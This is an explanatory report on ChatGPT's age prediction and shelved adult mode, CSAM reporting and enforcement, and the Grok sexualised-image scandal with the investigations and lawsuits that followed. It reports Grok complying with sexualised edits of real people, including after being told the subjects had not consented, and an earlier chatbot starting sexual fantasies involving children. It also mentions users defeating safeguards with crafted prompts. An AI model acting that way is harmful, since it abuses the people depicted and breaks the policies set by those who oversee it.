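OpenAI first described the system in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), saying it would apply the under-18 settings whenever it was unsure of someone's age or lacked information. It repeated this in January. It is unclear how strictly OpenAI follows the rule. A new account has almost no history, so a strict reading would start every new user in the teen version. But the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers, registered as 19-year-olds, kept their adult settings for a week while posing as younger teenagers. OpenAI evidently gives a lot of weight to the stated age, at least at first.

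Adults whom the system wrongly restricts can appeal through Persona, an outside identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI says it receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would always have a way to confirm their age. On its help page, OpenAI now guarantees this to adults who lose access to the adult version after an updated age prediction, and tells others to check whether verification is available for their account.

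A user who fails the check may keep the teen settings, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* mentions a limit on unsuccessful attempts. Such a limit is important because each attempt gives a minor another chance to pass by mistake. If a 16-year-old had an independent 10% chance of passing each attempt, the chance of passing at least once would be 27% in three attempts and 65% in ten.

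Italy requires some users to verify their age to keep using ChatGPT. OpenAI deactivates the accounts of those who miss the deadline. They can regain access by verifying their age through the payments company Stripe, but doing so does not remove the teen settings.

### How the main kinds of age check compare

Biometric Update reports that ChatGPT infers age from behaviour by default and uses selfie biometrics for appeals. These methods fail in different ways, as do the two simplest alternatives, asking users their age and checking an identity document.

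| Method | Typical error | Privacy cost | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Accepts whatever age the user gives | Very low | Very easy |
| Prediction from behaviour | Confuses teenagers with adults who have similar habits | The service analyses how everyone uses it | Harder, though shared accounts can mislead it |
| Facial age estimation | Can be several years out, which matters most near 18 | The user must submit an image of their face | Moderate, since an older person may take the check |
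| Identity document | Few errors if the document is genuine and belongs to the user | High, since it shows a name, birth date and photograph | Harder, though borrowed and forged documents remain a risk |

Self-declared ages are unreliable wherever children have a reason to lie. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, reported in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an account that listed their age as 18 or over.

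The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) independently tests software that estimates age from faces. In 2024 it reported that the best algorithm's average error on visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years a decade earlier, and that errors were almost always larger for women's faces. If that average applied to teenagers and the errors followed a bell curve centred on the true age, a 17-year-old would have about a 40% chance of being estimated as 18 or older. A service could reduce this to about 2% by accepting only people whose estimated age is at least 25, but it would then have to ask about 90% of 20-year-olds for a document. The best products may be more accurate than this on young faces.

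Identity documents avoid that problem because they state a birth date. But some adults have no suitable document, and others do not want to link their identity to an interest in erotica. They have some reason to worry. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said a breach at an outside supplier may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The supplier had been using them to review appeals about age.

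No comparable independent test exists for ChatGPT's behavioural predictions. The only error rates in public come from press reports about the planned adult mode.

### From Altman's announcement to the shelving

OpenAI had banned erotic uses of its models after a 2021 episode involving a customer's text-based role-playing game. In DT Next's *Moral hazard*, the person who then led OpenAI's product safety team recalls discovering that the game often turned into sexual fantasies, including some that involved children and some that the AI had started. One analysis found that more than 30% of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd". The former safety lead says that the main reason for the ban was how intensely users became emotionally attached to chatbots, and that OpenAI lacked the tools to manage erotica safely.

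On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman announced on X that OpenAI would loosen its rules, expand age checks, and allow erotica for verified adults in December. eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* recounts his argument that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many others. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that Altman had not told his staff beforehand.

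Adult content was commercially attractive. Fortune (2025) cited an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that adult-focused AI platforms had taken 14.5% of a market that the subscription site OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the magazine that OpenAI had probably seen "a strong demand signal from users".

OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December. That month, Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said she expected it in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI released age prediction in January, and Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) described it as a step in the company's preparations to allow adult content.

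In January, OpenAI also told its council of outside advisers on wellbeing and AI that it was going ahead with adult mode. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) relates that people familiar with the meeting later told The Wall Street Journal the advisers were "unanimous—and furious". One adviser warned that OpenAI could be creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

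In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch again without setting a new date. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said that other work was "a higher priority for more users right now" and that "getting the experience right will take more time". Later that month, the Journal published its account of the advisers' objections and the age-prediction errors.

According to Sriram, writing for Reuters, the Financial Times then reported on 26 March that OpenAI had shelved the project indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed that the project was on hold. More than five months later, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that OpenAI was still studying the idea but had no launch date. OpenAI had announced no launch by early December 2026, so adult mode was still on hold then.

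### The trouble with training the models

Published accounts of the technical trouble all trace back to the Financial Times. According to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI struggled both to train models that had previously avoided erotic content and to remove illegal behaviour such as bestiality and incest.

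A company can find it hard to make a chatbot write erotica, even though users have often coaxed chatbots into it, because a commercial product has to do it reliably. A model with years of refusal training might stop halfway through a scene, and training that removes those refusals can also weaken the ones the developer wants to keep. Business Today says the models had to produce "nuanced adult conversations", which presumably requires more than removing a block.

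Accounts of the second difficulty differ. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* says OpenAI could not reliably filter illegal content out of the training material. Newser also reports illegal material in sexual datasets, and Business Today mentions "dataset challenges". The Next Web instead says the models' outputs were hard to filter.

Three of these accounts attribute the problem to the data, but they all retell one newspaper story, so their number is weak evidence. The versions are also compatible, because a model trained on a collection that contains incest stories will probably write some. The accounts agree that OpenAI had trouble keeping these themes out, but they do not establish whether the forbidden scenes came from examples the engineers had failed to remove or from the models' ability to combine permitted elements.

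If the examples were the cause, OpenAI could label its data more carefully or commission a smaller collection from writers, but cleaner data would help less if the models combined elements by themselves. No account reports how often the forbidden themes appeared or how much OpenAI's filters caught, and none mentions sexual content involving minors as part of this particular problem. The Next Web concludes that the feature was "resistant to being built safely", which goes further than the evidence, because the sources described difficulties and not a failed attempt to meet a stated standard.

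### What a 12% error rate would mean

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age prediction had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. It also cited an internal estimate that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. If that error rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors would be classed as adults.

NDTV's summary of the Journal's story says the system had this error rate "at one stage during testing", so it may have improved since. The Financial Times gave an error rate of more than 10%, and OpenAI replied that its system performed in line with industry standards. Secondhand reports do not make clear which kind of error the Financial Times meant. The Next Web understood it to mean that the system could misclassify about one in ten of all users. With 800 million weekly users, the figure in a January Reuters story carried by LexisNexis, that would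 be 80 million people, most of them probably adults whom the system had restricted by mistake.

The 12 million figure also doesn't show how many children would have seen erotica. Many would not have looked for it, but even 1% would be 120,000 children a week. The number also depends on what OpenAI meant by a "verified" adult. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* says the app's code included planned age verification for users 18 and over, while The Next Web says OpenAI relied on prediction instead of hard identity checks. Errors in the prediction would have mattered much less if everyone who wanted adult mode had to show a document. If a prediction of "adult" was enough, all 12 million would have had access.

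OpenAI could have missed fewer minors by lowering its threshold for putting an account in the under-18 group, but it would then have wrongly restricted more adults. OpenAI has not published the share of adults it wrongly restricts, so the table assumes 5% when the system misses 12% of minors. It also assumes 100 million minors, 700 million adults, and scores that follow bell curves of equal width in both groups.

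| Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors | Share of restricted accounts that belong to adults |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (20 million) | 2.4% (17 million) | 17% |
| 12% (12 million) | 5% (35 million) | 28% |
| 5% (5 million) | 12% (84 million) | 47% |
| 1% (1 million) | 31% (218 million) | 69% |

In this example, cutting the number of missed minors from 12 million to 5 million would restrict another 49 million adults. Going from 5 million to 1 million would restrict 134 million more. Adults outnumber minors seven to one, so even a small increase in the share of adults wrongly restricted affects many people.

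The errors would also cluster around the age limit. Seventeen-year-olds and 18-year-olds often attend the same schools and ask about the same things, so a system that estimates age from behaviour can hardly tell them apart. A 12% average could therefore combine a low error rate for 13-year-olds with a very high one for 17-year-olds. Most people would find that less alarming than a uniform 12%, but the reports don't break the figure down by age.

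A company can avoid some of this trade-off by using age prediction for general settings and asking for stronger proof, such as an identity document, only from people who want erotica. Some American states already require pornography sites to get such proof from visitors. Texas requires it of sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, and the US Supreme Court upheld that law in June 2025. ChatGPT would probably fall below that threshold, but the prospect of further laws made an error-prone age check riskier for OpenAI.

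### The reasons for stopping

OpenAI said publicly that it shelved the project to concentrate on its main products and because there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" about the effects of erotic chats and users' attachment to AI. It said it wanted to do long-term research first. Reports of training difficulties and investors' doubts come from anonymous sources.

The advisers' ethical objection was mostly about emotional attachment. The Journal reported that employees had flagged further risks inside the company. The Decoder lists these as the risks that users might use the chatbot compulsively, drift towards more extreme content, and let it displace their real-world social and romantic relationships. Some staff also doubted that an erotic chatbot fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. A former senior employee told the Financial Times that the issue had contributed to their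 departure, and that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family".

Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Several things had increased that risk by March 2026. xAI's Grok had caused a scandal by producing sexual images of real people, including children. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it had listed them among the main risks to its business. OpenAI was also preparing for a possible stock-market listing as early as the end of the year, according to Business Today.

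The timing suggests that commercial considerations mattered a lot. The advisers' objections in January had not changed OpenAI's decision. In early March the company still said it intended to release adult mode, and no account reports a new technical setback in the weeks before it stopped. The week it shelved adult mode, OpenAI also announced that it would close its video generator Sora, as part of a retreat from what executives called "side quests". A company making such cuts might have dropped adult mode even if the models had worked well. But the technical problems made the product more expensive and more likely to embarrass OpenAI, so they probably strengthened the investors' case.

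### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI also uses age prediction for ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched on 18 August 2026 and expected to roll out worldwide within two weeks. Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, or who the system predicts is under 18, gets this version automatically and keeps the same account.

The Next Web reports that the teen version does more than block sexual and romantic role-play. The chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, imply that it has feelings or call itself a friend. Teenagers get more frequent reminders to take breaks, and they or their parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. OpenAI also shows no ads on these accounts. These rules address the same worry about attachment that the advisers had raised about erotica for adults.

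Prediction errors do less harm here than they would have in adult mode. A 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult loses the additional protections but gets the ordinary version of ChatGPT, which still declines most erotica. Those protections are also imperfect, according to a Common Sense Media assessment that Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. An adult whom the system takes for a teenager loses some role-play and sensitive content until they verify their age. OpenAI can therefore set a lower threshold for treating someone as a teenager than it could if every wrongly restricted adult had to hand over a document to keep using the service.

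Errors in the appeal last longer than errors by the behavioural model, whose estimate can change as it gathers more evidence. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once Persona has confirmed that they are an adult, so a teenager who passes by mistake could keep adult settings no matter how young they sound in later conversations.

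## Enforcement on live services and the Grok image scandal

Once a service has decided which rules apply to a user, it must decide what to do when a classifier flags that user for breaking one. It can act on the message, the account, or the person behind the account.

### What follows a flag

Blocking one answer is the mildest step. Suspending or banning an account affects everything else the person does with it, so it calls for stronger evidence, as does a report to NCMEC.

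When OpenAI confirms a case of CSAM, it bans the account immediately, without taking milder steps first, and reports the user to NCMEC, whether the person uploaded the material or only asked for it. If the abuse seems to be continuing, staff investigate further and send a supplementary report for priority handling. Some users have uploaded abuse images and asked ChatGPT to describe them. Refusing is not enough then, because the user already has the illegal file. OpenAI also bans users who try to obtain stories that sexualise minors, but reports them to NCMEC only when apparent CSAM is involved. An investigations team looks for banned users who open new accounts.

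In November 2026, OpenAI added warnings to ChatGPT that come with a 24-hour pause. The company already bans people in confirmed cases, so the warnings are presumably for less clear or less serious conduct. A warning may stop someone before they commit a crime, but a determined offender also learns from it that they have been detected. Some evidence comes from Pornhub's British site, which showed a warning and a chatbot to people who searched for abuse material. Researchers at the University of Tasmania evaluated the trial in 2024 and found no second such search in about 82% of the sessions that triggered the warning. Some of those people would have stopped anyway, and others may have searched elsewhere.

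### What the number of reports measures

American law requires companies to report apparent CSAM that they know about, but not to search for it. The number of reports a company sends therefore depends partly on how hard it searches.

Wired reported that OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, about 80 times the 947 it sent in the first half of 2024. But the number of items in those reports rose only 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. The average report covered more than three items in 2024 and about one in 2025, so much of the increase came from how OpenAI grouped items into reports.

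ChatGPT also had about four times as many weekly users in August 2025 as a year earlier, so reported items per user rose nearly sixfold. If OpenAI had gone from catching 10% of abusive items to catching 57%, that would produce the same rise even if users' behaviour had not changed. OpenAI said that it had expanded its capacity to review flags and that more of its products accepted images. Abuse per user may also have increased, but the counts cannot show by how much.

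NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, and Bloomberg found that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had scanned its AI training data for known abuse images. Amazon said it deliberately set a threshold that produced many false positives. The total is therefore a very poor measure of how often people used AI to make such images.

A low number of reports can also be misleading. According to ROOST, a small group of companies sends the vast majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. Business Insider found that xAI had sent NCMEC no reports in 2024. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, published in September, cites xAI as saying that in 2026 it has suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports, which led to at least 244 arrests. Grok probably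 attracted more abuse in 2026, but the rise from zero also means that xAI had begun to report what it found.

### What app builders must do themselves

A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models has to do some of the enforcement itself. OpenAI makes developers responsible for their users' compliance with the law. It sees only what the app sends to its models, so only the developer can detect images that users exchange in the app's own chat.

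OpenAI advises developers to link every upload to a user, register with NCMEC or a local hotline, and decide in advance who reviews flags and who can impose sanctions. It also advises them to keep records such as IP addresses and device identifiers, which help investigators find a suspect and help the developer recognise a banned user who returns. For riskier products, including those that generate or edit images, OpenAI suggests limiting how many requests a user can make and assessing risks before launch and after any major change.

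When OpenAI detects abuse by an app's user, it notifies the developer, who can then ban that person. If the developer fails to deal with persistent abuse, OpenAI bans the developer. The safety identifiers described earlier make it less likely that one person's misuse will disrupt the whole app.

Most of this is impossible for a developer that publishes its model's weights. When someone runs the model on their own computer, the developer has no account to suspend and sees no prompts or images to report. Removing the model from a hosting site, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5, does not affect existing copies. If an app runs an open model on its own servers, its operator can choose to restore the account checks.

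A US class action will test whether the original developer is still responsible. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs added Stability AI as a defendant in July. They allege that the company released an early version of Stable Diffusion with safeguards that other developers could bypass, and later weakened stronger safeguards after users complained. No court has ruled on these allegations.

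### Grok's "spicy" setting

xAI controlled Grok's servers and its users' accounts, so it had all the means of enforcement that a publisher of open weights lacks. Its written policy allowed adult content but prohibited pornographic likenesses of real people and any sexualisation of children. The product did not reliably apply those exclusions.

In August 2025, xAI released Grok Imagine, which generates images and turns them into short videos. A reporter for The Verge applied the tool's "spicy" preset to a picture of a well-known singer and received a partly nude video, although she had not asked for nudity. A user could therefore break xAI's policy just by choosing a setting xAI provided.

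The larger scandal began in late December 2025, after xAI made it easier to edit images on X, the social network owned by the same company. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to change the person's clothing or pose. Victims had not uploaded anything to an AI service. Grok posted the result publicly in the same conversation, so the person who requested it did not have to share it themselves.

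xAI had few people to deal with this. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

### How many images Grok made

Four outside estimates used different definitions and periods. AI Forensics, a European research group, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and the images it produced. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* summarises its results. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher whose work Bloomberg reported, counted what Grok's public account posted over 24 hours. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, each used AI models to classify a sample of the account's images and estimated totals from it.

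| Source | Period | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 53% contained people in "minimal attire"; 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or "undressed" images an hour |
| The New York Times | Nine days to 8 January | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, out of 4.4 million images |
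| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children |

The New York Times figure works out to about 8,300 images an hour and CCDH's to about 11,400, so the three counts are of the same order of magnitude. CCDH's count is the highest partly because it also covered men and children and included people in swimwear or underwear. CCDH did not examine the requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many images were edits made without consent and how many showed adults who had asked for pictures of themselves, or people who did not exist.

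CCDH found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in a random sample of 20,000 Grok images, and scaled this up to an estimate of about 23,000 among 4.6 million. That does not support Vergnolle's claim that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of CSAM, because CCDH defined "sexualised" broadly and judging age from a picture is unreliable. AI Forensics' 2% figure has a similar problem, because Google's Gemini model estimated the ages and the age group includes 18-year-olds, who are adults.

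On the other hand, all four studies looked only at public posts on X. None counted images that people made privately in the Grok app, so the total for the period was probably higher than any of these figures.

### xAI's restrictions and whether they worked

xAI's first response was to blame users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a statement by X's safety account that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as people who upload it. Such sanctions apply only after Grok has made the image, and they did not address edits that were degrading but lawful. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had generated. He also said that Grok would refuse illegal requests, and that when hostile prompts produced something unexpected, xAI fixed the bug at once.

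On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make images and gave X payment details for those who still could. But subscribers could make the same edits as before, and people could still use the separate Grok app for free.

Less than a week later, X said the public account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. X also said it would block users from generating such images where they were illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Because this block depended on location, users in different places could send Grok the same request about the same woman and get different answers.

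After these announcements, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues, all clothed, and asked for sexualised edits. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Grok produced such images even when the reporters said that the subjects had not consented. xAI sent its standard reply, "Legacy Media Lies", instead of answering Reuters' detailed questions.

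Reuters also found that the public account was no longer producing as many images as before, so the January restrictions seem to have worked much better on Grok's public posts than in its private chats. They stopped strangers from seeing a new edit within seconds, but did much less to stop someone from making one and sharing it elsewhere.

Both rounds of testing took place before 6 February, when creating or requesting such an image became an offence in Britain. Sharing one was already illegal. xAI may have narrowly interpreted its promise about places where such images are "illegal", which would explain some of the results from reporters in Britain.

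### Could xAI have blocked the requests narrowly?

Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, thinks it could have done so easily. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026), he describes building a classifier in about an hour that flags requests to undress or sexualise real people in existing photographs but ignores requests for new images of fictional characters. He concludes that platforms that fail to prevent this harm have "decided not to".

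Willner has a commercial interest in this conclusion because he co-founded Zentropi, which makes the tool. He gives no figures for precision or recall. He tested the classifier only on the examples from X that he had used to build it, and he expects it to be somewhat less accurate on others. His experiment therefore does not show how many requests the classifier would miss on a live service.

There are better reasons to think he is mostly right. The service can already detect whether a user is asking it to edit a photograph, which is one of the deciding facts. It cannot determine whether the person in the photograph has consented, but it can refuse all sexualised edits of real people. Because this rule applies to everyone, it also protects children without an age estimate. It would wrongly stop some adults from making such edits to pictures of themselves, but they could still generate erotic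 images of invented people.

Forbidden requests were also common. If they made up half of all edit requests, which is in line with the estimates for January, a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have a precision of about 95%. In the earlier example, where 1 message in 10,000 was forbidden, precision was below 1%.

Reuters sent similar requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and a Llama model, and all three refused. This shows that refusal was technically possible, but not that a company could refuse these requests while still allowing adult content, because OpenAI and Google also restrict sexual images in general. Willner's classifier is more direct evidence on that point, although he tested it only lightly.

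A narrow filter would still have let many images through at first. If it had caught 90% of 3 million forbidden requests, 300,000 would have got past it. Willner observes that people barely tried to disguise their requests, but they didn't need to while Grok was complying. Some would have changed their wording once a filter stopped them, and xAI would have had to keep revising the classifier's written policy.

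The scale of the January images therefore seems to result mainly from xAI's choices. The company offered a sexual preset, connected an image editor to a public social network, employed very few safety staff, and charged for the feature before restricting what it could do. Musk's explanation about hostile prompts does not account for users who asked openly, or reporters who told Grok that the subject objected. Technical limits would better explain a few failures at a company that had installed a serious filter. They also matter more for categories such as sexual fiction involving minors, where no attached photograph signals the problem.

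### Investigations in Britain

Ofcom, the media regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). The Act requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Intimate images and CSAM count as illegal content under the same rules whether they are AI-made or photographs.

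The Act is less suited to an image generator that a person uses alone. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Act generally covers a chatbot's pictures only if other users can see them or if they are pornographic, and for pornographic pictures it requires the service to check users' ages. Ofcom could therefore examine how X handled an illegal edit that Grok posted publicly, but not the same edit in a private chat.

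Ofcom's investigation of X was still open in early December. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, Ofcom has narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and has made no findings. It had also discovered that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X. That problem was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed it immediately. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

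The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, opened a separate investigation on 3 February that covers xAI as well as X. The office is examining whether the companies used people's personal data lawfully and built in adequate safeguards. The investigation avoids the gap in the Online Safety Act because data-protection law applies to a photograph of an identifiable person even if nobody else sees the edited version.

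### The European Union's old and new rules

The European Commission opened its own investigation of X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that it classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item" in one of them. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is part of X's service or closely connected to it. If platforms can leave chatbots out of these assessments, they will not have to assess some of the features most likely to cause harm.

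The Commission had not announced a decision by early December. It can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover under the Act. The €120 million fine it had already imposed on X concerned transparency rules, not Grok's images. The US government is supporting Musk's attempt to overturn that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February as part of a criminal investigation that includes the deepfakes.

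A more specific rule took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The rule, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), bans AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that make CSAM. Large companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

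The ban applies to a general-purpose generator like Grok if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent them reliably. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of these measures. The availability of cheap classifiers could therefore become evidence against a provider that did not use one. The images must also be possible "without requiring significant technical modification", so a developer of an open model might argue that it is not responsible for versions that others have retrained.

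The ban will also need enforcement against companies much less visible than xAI. A day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge the law, but Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much unless regulators vigorously enforce the existing ones.

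### Laws and lawsuits in the United States

The Take It Down Act, which became federal law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act deals with publication, so it does not require a company to stop its model from making the image. It covers only nudity and sexual acts, which leaves out many of the January edits that put people in swimwear.

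Minnesota went further with a law that took effect on 1 August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) explains that the law bars companies from letting users generate realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photograph. The penalty can reach $500,000 per violation. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) points out that the law also covers consensual images and could even apply when people edit pictures of themselves, although TechSpot describes it as a ban on non-consensual images.

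xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment and could cover harmless pictures of shirtless men or political satire. It calculated that 100,000 such images would cost a company $50 billion. It also objected that the law has no safe harbor, so a company with an excellent filter would still be liable for whatever got past it. If a filter missed only 100 images, the penalties could reach $50 million. A company facing that risk has a strong reason to block a much broader category than the legislature had in mind, and Techdirt quotes xAI's filing that it would have "no practical choice" but to restrict Grok's image editing. Techdirt found no announcement of such restrictions after the law took effect.

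A federal judge refused to block the law on 31 July and again on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited so long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed on the day of the second ruling, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that an appeals court halted enforcement on 2 October while the case continues. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges think the law is unconstitutional.

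People whose photographs Grok altered have sued xAI. In September, a California federal judge refused to pause a proposed class action by women or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In the case that also names Stability AI, one plaintiff, a minor, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a single photograph of her. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action, which alleges that xAI trains Grok on abusive images Grok itself generated. The claim is unproven, but if it is true, each failure of the filter could make later ones more likely.

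xAI maintains that it strictly prohibits sexualised images of people without their consent and that the users who make them are responsible. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom police had already arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors, alleging that he had used Grok to make CSAM in breach of its terms of service. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, writes that it is thought to be the first case an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. xAI says the man designed his prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards, and it wants damages and a permanent court order against him. In a separate claim before the High Court in London, xAI is the defendant, and the judges will have to consider whether a developer is liable for what its users make.
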